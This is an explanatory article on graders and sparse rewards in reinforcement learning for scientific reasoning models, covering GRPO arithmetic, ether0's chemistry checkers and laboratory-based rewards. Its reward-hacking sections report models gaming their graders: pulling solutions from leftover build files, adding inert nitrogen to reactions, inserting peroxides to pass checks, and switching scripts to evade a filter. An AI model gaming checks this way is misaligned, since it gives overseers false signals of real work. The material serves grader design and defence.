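# Automatic Graders for Scientific Reasoning and the Problem of Sparse Rewards in AI Training

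## Graders, rewards and the training loop

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour that scored well more likely. A large language model can learn this way without worked examples of good reasoning to copy, but it needs tasks and a grader, which is anything that turns the model's output into a score. A grader can be a checker, which is a program such as a unit test, a proof checker or a piece of chemistry software, or a judge, which is a language model that reads and marks answers. Much of the literature calls both "verifiers".

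*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, traces the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to an open training recipe called Tülu 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason from automatic grades alone. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

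That work centred on mathematics and programming. AI companies have since moved into science. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, from October 2026, argues that their main reason is probably to improve their models, because they are running out of hard test questions and unsolved mathematics offers very hard tasks with provable answers. Company researchers talk more about curiosity, and drug development could also be profitable.

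### One training step

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, trained its chemistry model ether0 on tasks such as proposing a molecule with a given formula. For the formula C₉H₈O₄, the policy, meaning the model in training treated as a distribution over possible outputs, might make eight attempts. Each complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the policy samples its words at random. One might end in aspirin and another in caffeic acid, which both have the right formula, while the other six get the atoms wrong. A checker counts the atoms and returns 1 for each of the two correct answers and 0 for each of the others. For ether0, the checker was the chemistry package RDKit, and an answer in the wrong format also scored 0 (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*).

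The training algorithm now has to turn grades into changes. Both ether0 and DeepSeek-R1 used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same task. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and a wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact values depend on a convention. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.

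When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages in a group depend only on the fraction $q$ of correct rollouts, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) writes them in those terms. A correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. A single success among eight rollouts therefore gets +2.65, while each success in a group with seven gets only +0.38. If all eight rollouts get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, which is a serious problem for hard scientific tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards as a trade-off, because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division.

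The algorithm then updates the model's parameters to make the words of the two correct rollouts more probable and those of the six wrong ones less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can push those probabilities, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy. Every word in a rollout has the same advantage, so when muddled reasoning ends in a correct answer, the update reinforces the reasoning too.

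DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training repeated this process for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million grades. If each grade had required an hour-long laboratory experiment, and the experiments were done one at a time, the run would have taken about 600 years.

### The two errors of a grader

A grader can accept wrong work (a false positive) or reject right work (a false negative). A program that passes every supplied test but fails on other inputs is a false positive. A checker that compares text may produce a false negative when it finds "0.5" and its key has "1/2". Whether a grader has made either error depends on what the designer wanted. In the formula task, an unstable structure that nobody could make is a good answer if only the atom count matters, but a false positive if the designer wanted a usable molecule. The ether0 team therefore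 added a check for plausible structures.

Rule-based checkers can reject half of a model's correct science answers, but they miss far fewer in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accepted a wrong answer and recognised 86% to 93% of the right ones. On general-science questions, they recognised only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

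How much harm does this do to training? Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the gap between the two, 0.7, is left to learn from. In general the gap is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho^{-}$ the false-negative rate. (The division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.) With $J$ above zero the policy should still learn, only more slowly. At zero the grades carry no information, and below zero they push the policy towards wrong answers.

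This arithmetic assumes that errors are random and unrelated to a rollout's content. Some policies tolerate many such errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, so $J$ is a poor predictor of how a given model will perform. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

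Grader errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a policy can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a grader that accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The model ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% after the same training with a sound grader. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

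### Reward hacking

The "python" result is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. Reward hacking requires no intention, because the training update reinforces whatever scored well. If a shortcut scores more reliably than doing the task, the model learns to use the shortcut more often.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, put this into symbols. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the grader accepts, and $q$ now the share of those accepted outputs that are actually wrong. If the grader never rejects correct work, the share of correct outputs is $p(1-q)$. Say acceptance rises from 50% to 60% during training while the wrong share of accepted outputs rises from 10% to 40%. The reward curve looks healthy, and correct outputs have fallen from 45% to 36%. Reward and correctness part ways whenever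 the loss from a growing $q$ outweighs the gain from a growing $p$, or

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where the dots mean rates of change. There is also a feedback loop, since the larger the hacked share already is, the more weight hacks carry in the next update.

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot reliably detect hacks from the training logs alone. Two runs can produce identical logs even when all the accepted answers are correct in one and some are hacks in the other, so no monitor that uses only the logs can tell the runs apart. Someone has to check by other means whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct.

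Developers who look for reward hacking find plenty of it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training models for programming and tool use, describes models that recovered reference solutions from leftover build files and software caches on a set of coding tasks called CodeWorld. In one early run, 12.33% of all attempts on those tasks and 42.84% of the rewarded attempts did this. The developers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

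The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fuller set of precautions. Its developers ran each submitted program in a separate environment, deleted project history that might expose the solution, and had a judge inspect every submission that passed. Submissions the judge classed as hacks scored zero. The developers also looked for the opposite error by examining tasks that no rollout solved and checking whether the hidden tests relied on assumptions the task never stated.

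Some loopholes exist even without faulty code. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) counts lucky guessing as one, in tasks with few possible answers. On a four-option question, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a group of eight guesses contains at least one correct answer about 90% of the time. GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess.

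### Why mathematics and code came first

A Sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, an example of the solve–verify asymmetry. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy gives a similar but shorter list: a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

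Not every task is easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Wei also gives the example of a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test.

People can widen the gap in effort between solving and checking by working in advance. Once someone has solved a competition problem and written down the answer, checking a proposed answer takes almost no effort. Test cases do the same for code. Progress came first in mathematics and programming largely because large stocks of problems already had answers or tests, which software could apply millions of times.

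Wei's evidence for his "law" is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular. This weakens his argument, because if the popular benchmarks were all easy to check, AI's results on them can't show how it would have done on the others. The mechanism is still plausible, because a fast and accurate grader allows many updates, each with a clear signal.

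Science only partly fits this picture, because an answer key requires someone to know the answer already, and in research usually nobody does. Formal proofs are a rare exception, since a proof checker can test a new proof. Narayanan and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that scientific solutions are often straightforward to assess and much harder to produce. For example, a chemist can measure a molecule's solubility far more easily than design a molecule with the required solubility. The argument is good for solubility but poor for diets, because it is hard to assess how well a diet works.

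### A ladder of scientific tasks

Some scientific tasks are much easier to grade reliably than others. The table lists six in rough order, from easiest to hardest.

| Task | What the grader has to go on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | A reference answer | Right answers in an unexpected form; lucky guesses |
| Designed molecule | Chemistry software for structure; a predictive model or a measurement for properties | Predictions can be wrong; measurements are slow |
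| Data analysis | A known result, or code re-run on the same data | Several defensible analyses may disagree |
| Paper replication | The published results, and a list of parts to reproduce | Long runs; partial success is hard to score |
| Research plan | A rubric (a list of weighted criteria) that a judge applies | A plan can meet every criterion and still fail in practice |
| New theory | Later experiments and the judgement of other scientists | The verdict may take decades |

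The order is loose, and a developer can change a task's place in it by posing the task differently. No program accurately predicts how an arbitrary molecule smells or which receptors it binds. The ether0 team turned such questions into multiple choice, with options whose properties experiments had already established, so that a simple text comparison could grade the answers. This changed a design problem into a short-answer problem. The drawback is that the model only picks from a list and can sometimes earn a reward by guessing.

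*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A negative result may mean that the hypothesis was wrong or that the cells were in poor condition.

A good experiment may not even be available to test a new theory. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes round the Sun. His critics objected that the stars should then shift slightly over the year. The stars do shift, but no one measured it until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

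## Checking answers with code, scientific software and reference answers

Graders can check any number of answers against the result of one finished experiment, and FutureHouse built the training set for its ether0 model on that basis. Narayanan and colleagues collected 640,730 problems from 13 sources and tried to use only molecules that chemists had made. Their later NeurIPS abstract gives a smaller number, 577,790. Every answer is a molecule or a reaction, which the model writes in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. Software can parse SMILES, so most of ether0's graders are ordinary code.

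| Task | Problems | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility edit | 115,977 | A modified molecule whose predicted solubility moves the right way, within limits on what may change |
| Name to structure | 74,994 | The molecule that a systematic chemical name describes |
| Completion | 74,990 | Text that turns a fragment into a valid molecule |
| Functional group | 74,562 | The right formula, plus one to three requested groups of atoms |
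| Structure elucidation | 74,164 | A molecule sufficiently similar to the true one |
| Retrosynthesis | 67,252 | Purchasable ingredients that should react to give the target |
| Reaction prediction | 61,205 | The recorded main product |
| Description to structure | 54,148 | The molecule that a text describes |
| Molecular formula | 18,738 | The right number of each kind of atom |
| Multiple choice | about 16,000 | The option that matches the key |

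### Exact matches and near matches

The same molecule can be written as text in many ways. CCO and OCC both represent ethanol, for example, but a plain text comparison would reject one of them. For tasks with a single right answer, such as reaction prediction, the checker therefore converts the model's answer and the reference to one standard form before comparing them. This form includes the arrangement of atoms in space, so a mirror image of the right molecule can score 0.

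Other tasks have many right answers, so the checker tests whether an answer meets certain conditions instead. In the completion task, the model has to finish an incomplete SMILES string. In one example from FutureHouse's published code, the string breaks off inside an open bracket. The checker rejects the continuation CCC, which never closes the bracket, and accepts one that closes it and adds a ring of six carbon atoms.

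Structure elucidation falls in between. The model has to work out the structure of a compound from an organism, given its formula and some background on the organism. This information is not enough to single out one molecule, so the team settled for a close match. Software describes each molecule as a set of small overlapping patches, each made up of an atom and its neighbours up to two bonds away. It then computes the Tanimoto similarity

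$$T = \frac{c}{a + b - c}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of distinct patches in the two molecules and $c$ is the number they share. An answer passes if $T$ is at least 0.7. Suppose the true molecule has 40 patches and the answer has 42. With 34 in common, $T = 34/48 \approx 0.71$ and the answer passes, but with 33 in common, $T = 33/49 \approx 0.67$ and it fails.

A grader that passes any molecule similar enough to the reference answer can pass a wrong one. Lowering the similarity threshold would reject fewer reasonable answers but accept more wrong ones, and no setting removes both errors. Molecules that score as similar can also behave very differently in the body.

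### Retrosynthesis

A retrosynthesis problem is to find one reaction that would make a given target molecule. No answer key could list every workable reaction, so the checker runs two tests. Every starting material must appear in a catalogue of compounds for sale, and a separate model, the Molecular Transformer, must predict that the reaction yields the target.

The team made the targets by combining purchasable fragments according to known reaction types, so it expected each problem to have at least one solution. It then checked answers against a much larger catalogue so that routes other than its own could pass.

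This rule took several rounds to develop. In the 2026 Latent Space podcast *Automating Science*, FutureHouse co-founder Andrew White said the model kept finding loopholes. At one stage it added nitrogen gas to its reactions. Nitrogen can be bought and takes no part in the chemistry, so it could satisfy a loosely written requirement for purchasable ingredients. The model also used acid–base reactions that move a single atom, in which the starting material is almost the finished product.

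White eventually built a huge catalogue of purchasable compounds. When every ingredient must be purchasable, adding nitrogen no longer helps, and the acid–base trick works only if the near-copy of the target is in the catalogue.

The catalogue sits in a Bloom filter, which is a compact way of storing a list as a long row of bits. Adding a compound switches on a few bits at positions computed from its SMILES, and a lookup checks whether all of those bits are on. A listed compound always passes. An unlisted one passes only if other compounds happen to have switched on the same bits. With $n$ compounds, $m$ bits in the row and $k$ bits per compound, the chance of this is roughly

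$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

If the row has ten bits for every listed compound, and each compound switches on seven bits, the false-positive rate is about 0.8%. That is low, but an unlisted compound that passes once will pass every time, so a policy could in principle learn to use it.

The Molecular Transformer is probably a bigger source of error. It predicted the right product for only 64.1% of ether0's held-out reaction-prediction problems. After 46,000 training examples, ether0 itself reached 70% on the same test, so it became better at predicting reactions than the model that graded its retrosynthesis. The Molecular Transformer may do better on the retrosynthesis targets, since those came from standard reaction types.

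### Molecules that only satisfy the count

Almost all the difficulty in the formula task came from the added check for plausible structures. The team first tried hand-written rules, machine-learning models and a standard score for how drug-like a molecule is, but the policy got around all of them. It inserted peroxides, which contain two oxygen atoms bonded to each other, to add oxygen, and hydrazines, which contain two nitrogen atoms bonded to each other, to increase solubility. White (2025) describes the many workarounds in a 3,500-word essay.

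Comparing proposed molecules with known chemistry finally worked. Narayanan and colleagues gathered molecules with some evidence that a chemist had made them, such as a recorded laboratory assay. They extracted the ring systems and the small patches around each atom, and stored both in Bloom filters. A proposed molecule passes only if the filters recognize all of its rings and patches. The check rejected many answers in the completion and formula tasks.

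A filter built from past molecules also rejects anything truly new. In White's podcast account, the model proposed compounds with six nitrogen atoms, which looked impossible. A paper in *Nature* then showed that six-nitrogen compounds can exist under extreme conditions. Such a filter would presumably have rejected them both before and after the paper was published. This limitation is acceptable for a model that designs ordinary drug-like molecules, but it is a serious drawback for one that is supposed to find new chemistry.

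Even with this filter, the policy used too many nitro groups (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens). These pass the filter because they are common in real chemistry, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. The team did not want to mark such answers wrong, so it removed them from most of the examples used to build the final model. For the last 50 of 434 training steps, it also gave correct answers a bonus point if they contained no nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines or certain other features.

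Because GRPO compares answers within a group, this bonus works against nitro groups only when the policy has also found a correct answer without the unwanted features. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, but two have no unwanted features and the other two contain nitro groups. The rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the two answers with nitro groups less likely. If the only correct answer of the four contains a nitro group, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, so training makes it more likely.

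The team used the same plausibility check to evaluate the finished model. This makes the training and test results comparable, but any loophole left in the check would raise both.

### What ether0's graders left out

None of these reward functions evaluates the model's reasoning, which got worse as training went on. The model made up chemicals, mixed in other alphabets and drifted off topic. It also coined words such as "reductamol", which appeared around step 50 and then became a regular part of its vocabulary (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025, in *ether0*, their announcement of the model).

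Before combining its specialist models into one, the team used a language model as a judge to remove the worst reasoning from the training examples. This raised test scores by a few percentage points. But after the judge removed the Arabic characters, the model started using Cyrillic ones, so the team added a simple program that detects other scripts, which was a better grader than the judge for this narrow job.

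### Multiple choice where no accurate test exists

The team kept multiple-choice questions for properties that no program predicts accurately, such as smell, toxicity and receptor binding. These questions make up only about 2.5% of the problems but 364 of ether0's 375 tasks, because each smell or receptor counts as a separate task.

To make good wrong options, the team picked molecules with structures similar to the right answer, then used their measured properties to decide which could serve as wrong options. To stop the model from passing the test by remembering molecules from training, the team linked any two molecules that appeared in the same question and kept each linked set entirely in the training data or entirely in the test. It did this for most properties.

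ether0 beat every other model in the comparison on open-ended tasks, but scored 50.1% on multiple choice, against 52.2% for OpenAI's o1. Narayanan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker multiple-choice results. They had far more open-ended problems, and many of those have several right answers, which leaves more to explore and makes memorising less useful.

Other developers use multiple choice to avoid comparing free-form answers. *WildSci* (2026) turns material from peer-reviewed papers into multiple-choice questions, so the checker only has to compare letters. But the model can then eliminate options or work backwards from them, which it couldn't do in real research, where no options are given.

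Guessing also dilutes the reward. If a model knows the answers to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses the rest among $k$ options, it scores

$$s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

A model that knows the answers to a third of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest will score about 50%, because about a quarter of its guesses will be right. About a third of its rewards then go to lucky guesses.

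### Free-form answers with a known reference

Most scientific answers lack a standard form that software can compute, as it can for molecules. If the reference is "0.5 mol/L", "500 mM" is right and "0.5 g/L" is usually wrong, although the wrong answer looks more like the reference. A program can convert units, round numbers and simplify algebra, but each rule covers only the variations its programmer thought of. This is why rule-based checkers missed roughly half of the right answers in general science.

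The usual alternative is a learned matcher, a language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers agree. The matcher only has to recognise whether the answers are equivalent, not solve the problem. This can still require reasoning, for instance when it takes several steps of algebra to show that two formulas are equal. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) therefore trains a matcher to reason before it decides.

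Two unrelated benchmarks from 2025, both called *VerifyBench*, measure how well such matchers work. Yan and colleagues test whether models can judge a response against a reference, and include a harder set of cases on which models disagreed. Li and colleagues use 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. They find that specialised matchers are the most accurate but tend to reject correct answers, while general-purpose models accept more correct answers but are less reliable at rejecting wrong ones.

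A matcher's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor predictor of how accurate its rewards will be on hard problems. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect responses, and the policy solves 5% of its problems. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are correct, and the matcher accepts 47.5 of them on average. It also accepts 5% of the 950 wrong ones, which is another 47.5, so half of all rewards go to wrong answers. If the policy solved half of its problems, only 5% of rewards would go to wrong answers.

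The gap $J$ from the first section is 0.9 in both cases, which would leave a strong average signal if errors were purely random, but a matcher's errors rarely are. On hard problems, a false positive is often the only accepted rollout in its group, so it gets a very large advantage, and the policy has few correct rollouts to learn from instead.

The reference answer can also be wrong. White reported that FutureHouse had examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of very hard questions, and judged about 30% of them likely to be invalid. When the reference answer is wrong, even a grader that matches answers perfectly will reward the error and penalize the correct answer. Such errors are most likely on the hardest questions, because few people can check them.

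### Rewards from the policy's own probabilities

Another approach replaces the matcher with the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a developer can let the policy reason about a question, insert the reference answer after the reasoning, and calculate that answer's probability. Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable.

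The obvious measure is the probability of the whole reference answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. This is the chance that the policy would write exactly that answer after the same reasoning, so it equals the average score that exact string matching would give over many sampled answers. It shrinks quickly with length. A 20-word answer whose words each have a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.12.

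*RLPR* (2025) takes the average instead:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi\left(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y^*_t$ the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of the reference answer, $T$ its length in tokens and $\pi$ the probability under the policy. The method then subtracts the score that the same reference gets without reasoning. If the average is 0.70 with reasoning and 0.55 without, the reward is 0.15. The reward is almost zero when the policy already gives the reference answer a high probability without reasoning.

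Averaging the probabilities, however, can give right and wrong answers nearly the same score. Suppose the reference is "sodium chloride". One rollout reaches the right compound but is about to write "NaCl", so the policy gives "sodium" a probability of 0.10 and then "chloride" 0.95. Another rollout wrongly settles on sodium chlorate, so the policy gives "sodium" 0.95 and "chloride" 0.02. The averages are 0.525 and 0.485. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.095 and 0.019, a fivefold difference, but brings back the problem with long answers.

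*Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) deals with wording more directly. It bases the reward on how likely the policy would be to produce the reference answer, given the answer it actually gave. If the policy treats "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as interchangeable, either should make the other likely, so the right answer earns a high reward even if its wording differs from the reference.

These methods take little compute and work in any field that has reference answers. However, they use the policy itself as the grader, so a policy that wrongly treats two compounds as the same will be rewarded for confusing them. Someone also has to supply a correct reference answer, so these methods can't replace software that tests new molecules.

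### A checklist for a sound checker

The following rules would have prevented or exposed most of these failures:

1. Before training, look for the cheapest answer that meets every written condition. If it is useless, add a condition. An inert gas in a reaction is the kind of answer to look for.
2. Convert answers to a standard form before comparing them, and try the checker on right answers in unusual forms.
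3. Apply each requirement to every part of an answer. "All the ingredients are on sale" is much harder to satisfy with a trick than "some are".
4. Make essential requirements pass-or-fail. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of its program-improving system AlphaEvolve, warns that if breaking a rule only subtracts points, the system may find that breaking it pays. It recommends a much heavier penalty or a plain statement that such solutions are invalid.
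5. Where possible, test plausibility against things that are known to exist, and estimate how many good new answers this will reject.
6. Have experts check a sample of the reference answers, especially on the hardest questions.
7. Measure false positives and false negatives separately, at the success rate the policy really has.
8. Make the grader repeatable. Google Cloud advises fixed random seeds, so that an answer can't win through a lucky run, and a check of the winning solutions on data that the search never used.
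9. Read accepted answers throughout training, because closing one loophole often sends the policy to the next.
10. Evaluate the finished model with at least one test that played no part in its training.

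## Rewards from predictive models and laboratory experiments

When a biologist switches off one gene in a cell, other genes can become more or less active. No program can calculate which ones the way RDKit counts atoms, and a real experiment needs living cells, equipment and time. A soft verifier avoids the wait by using a predictive model's estimate of the result as the reward. ether0's retrosynthesis grader already worked partly this way, because it relied on a model's prediction of what a reaction would produce.

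### How rbio1 learned from a model of the cell

In *rbio1*, Istrate and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with rewards from biological world models, which predict how cells behave. According to *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (2026), the language model answered questions about whether disturbing one gene changes the activity of another, and in which direction.

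Istrate and colleagues used two training schemes that need no new experiments. Reinforcement learning with experimental model feedback (RLEMF) takes its score from a model that predicts experimental results. Reinforcement learning from prior knowledge (RLPK) takes its score from what biologists already know, such as the recorded functions of genes.

Suppose the policy answers one yes-or-no question eight times, and the world model puts the probability of "yes" at 0.8. A simple soft reward would give 0.8 for each "yes" and 0.2 for each "no". If the answers split evenly, GRPO gives every "yes" an advantage of +1 and every "no" −1. The advantages would be the same if the probability were 0.51, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. A near coin-flip therefore affects the policy as much as a confident prediction. Without the division, the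 advantages would be ±0.3 at a probability of 0.8 and only ±0.01 at 0.51. A designer who wants the world model's uncertainty to affect training should drop the division or leave out the questions on which the model is unsure.

rbio1 achieved the best results to date on PerturbQA, a benchmark built from real gene-disturbance experiments, so its soft rewards did teach it some real biology. Istrate and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The benchmark result doesn't settle how much a model loses by learning from predictions instead of measurements, because the competing models differ in many other ways. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with predicted answers and one with measured answers, and test both on genes that neither had seen. It would also have to count the measurements that went into the predictor.

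Other developers train directly on recorded measurements. *PertReason* (2026) describes a model trained first on plentiful experimental labels and scarcer examples of good reasoning, and then with GRPO. *PertMind* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to similar data, where the model must answer whether a gene's activity goes up, goes down or does not change.

Before training, the PertMind team sampled up to 50 answers per question from the base model, Qwen3-4B. Nearly all were in a readable format, so most failures were mistakes about biology. The team also measured how often at least one answer to a question was right. This shows whether there will be any correct answers to reward during GRPO, but it is a poor measure of knowledge because it includes lucky guesses.

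Recorded measurements avoid the predictor's errors, but they only cover experiments that someone has already done. A predictor can grade an answer about any pair of genes, but its estimates are least trustworthy for pairs very different from those in its training data.

### Learning the predictor's mistakes

A policy that earns the maximum soft reward gives the predictor's preferred answer to every question, including the ones the predictor gets wrong. For example, a predictor might get 80 of 100 questions right. Before training, the policy gets 60 of those 80 right and 10 of the other 20. If training brings it to the maximum soft reward, it gets all 80 right and none of the other 20. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, even though it now gets 10 questions wrong that it used to get right.

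A policy trained on a predictor's scores may end up more accurate than the predictor if the predictor's errors follow no pattern, because the policy may learn only the general trends. But if the predictor is always wrong about a type of cell that was missing from its training data, the policy will probably learn that error too.

Developers can detect this by separately tracking how often the policy agrees with the predictor and with scientific labels. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that receives the output of specialised scientific models. It distinguishes rewards based on those models' predictions, which measure whether the language model uses their output, from rewards based on scientific labels, which measure whether it is right. If agreement with the predictions keeps rising while agreement with the labels stalls or falls, the policy is probably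 learning the predictor's errors.

The danger is greater in design tasks. A policy that answers fixed questions can only copy errors, but one that proposes its own molecules can find the molecules that the predictor overrates. ether0 did something similar when it added hydrazines to raise its solubility scores. Suppose each predicted score is the true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The average true quality of designs with predicted score $s$ is then

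$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; s$$

If true quality and prediction error have equal variance, on average half of a high predicted score is error. With both variances set to 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 random designs has an average predicted score of about 4.6 and an average true quality of about 2.3. Harder optimisation can increase the error because it moves the policy towards unusual designs, where the predictor has little data and is less accurate.

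### Combining exact checks with learned scores

Developers can rely less on a learned grader by running exact checks first. *P1-VL* (2026) describes a model for physics-olympiad problems with images and uses this approach to grade its answers, which are often formulas. A symbolic algebra program compares the formula with the reference answer, and a learned matcher catches correct answers that the program misses. If a problem asks for several results, the reward is the fraction that are correct.

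Suppose the algebra program recognises half of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones, while the matcher rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the pair rejects only 2.5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The gap $J$ is 0.925, compared with 0.5 for the program alone and 0.9 for the matcher alone. So the program adds little accuracy here, but it avoids running the matcher on every answer.

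This arrangement suits questions with a reference answer. For a new design, the exact checks can serve as pass-or-fail requirements, and the reward for proposals that pass can be a weighted average of several learned estimates that favors the more reliable ones. If the estimates' errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. For example, two estimates with error variances of 1 and 4 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The designer needs real measurements to find these variances and should check them again as the policy changes.

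Some exact checks already involve a physical device. *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant* (2025) proposes training a model to write quantum programs and rewarding it according to the percentage of unit tests each program passes on quantum hardware or a simulator. Quantum programs produce random outputs, so many tests have to compare frequencies. If a correct program should output 0 half the time, a test that accepts only 484 to 516 zeros in 1,000 runs will reject it about a third of the time, even without hardware errors.

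### Training on fresh measurements

Zitnik describes laboratory feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, and each of these properties causes a different problem for the training loop.

Cost limits how many grades a developer can buy. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which its Claude models designed proteins that bind to chosen target molecules. The blogger Joe Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, guessed that the laboratory work cost more than $100,000. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that the company tested 1,260 designs, or roughly $80 per design on Horsman's guess. At that price, the 5.3 million grades in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would cost more than $400 million.

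Twist tested the whole batch in less than three weeks. That is fast for a laboratory, but GRPO needs fresh rollouts from the updated policy at every step. If each step took three weeks, ether0's run of 434 steps would last 25 years, however many designs the laboratory could test at once. A developer could make several updates from one batch of results, but the policy would then drift away from the designs the laboratory had tested.

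GRPO can turn small measurement errors into large advantages, because it standardises the rewards within each group. Suppose four designs are equally good, but the instrument reads 1.02, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.98. After standardisation the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, which are as large as those for a real difference. An exact checker would have given all four the same reward, so there would have been no update. Averaging four measurements of each design would halve the noise, but standardisation would stretch the smaller differences back to the same size. A better remedy is to treat differences within the known measurement error as ties.

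Measurements made together can also share an error, which biologists call a batch effect. A new bottle of reagent or a warmer room may raise every reading on one plate of samples. If all the designs from a group of rollouts are on that plate, a constant shift does no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But if only four of eight equally good designs are on the plate with raised readings, those four get +1 and the other four get −1, and the policy learns from the difference between plates. Laboratories can reduce the problem by testing each group together and putting the same control sample on every plate.

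### 318,484 designs and 211 tests

A later protein project shows how few grades laboratory experiments provide. On 20 October 2026, Anthropic published a technical report on using Claude to design proteins that bind scorpion toxins. Claude generated 318,484 designs over 64 hours of autonomous work, according to Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó un antídoto contra el veneno de escorpión, pero no es así* (2026), which cites the report. Claude selected 180 for testing and added 31 with the team's help. Seventeen of these 211 designs met the binding criteria.

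So the laboratory tested about one design in 1,500. The 211 results would fill less than half of one DeepSeek-R1-Zero training step, which used 512 rollouts. With a success rate of 8%, about half of all groups of eight would contain no success and provide no training signal. At that rate, 211 pass-or-fail results carry at most 85 bits of information, about as much as 11 characters of plain text. The laboratories also measured how strongly each protein bound, and a reward based on those measurements could separate weak binders from complete failures.

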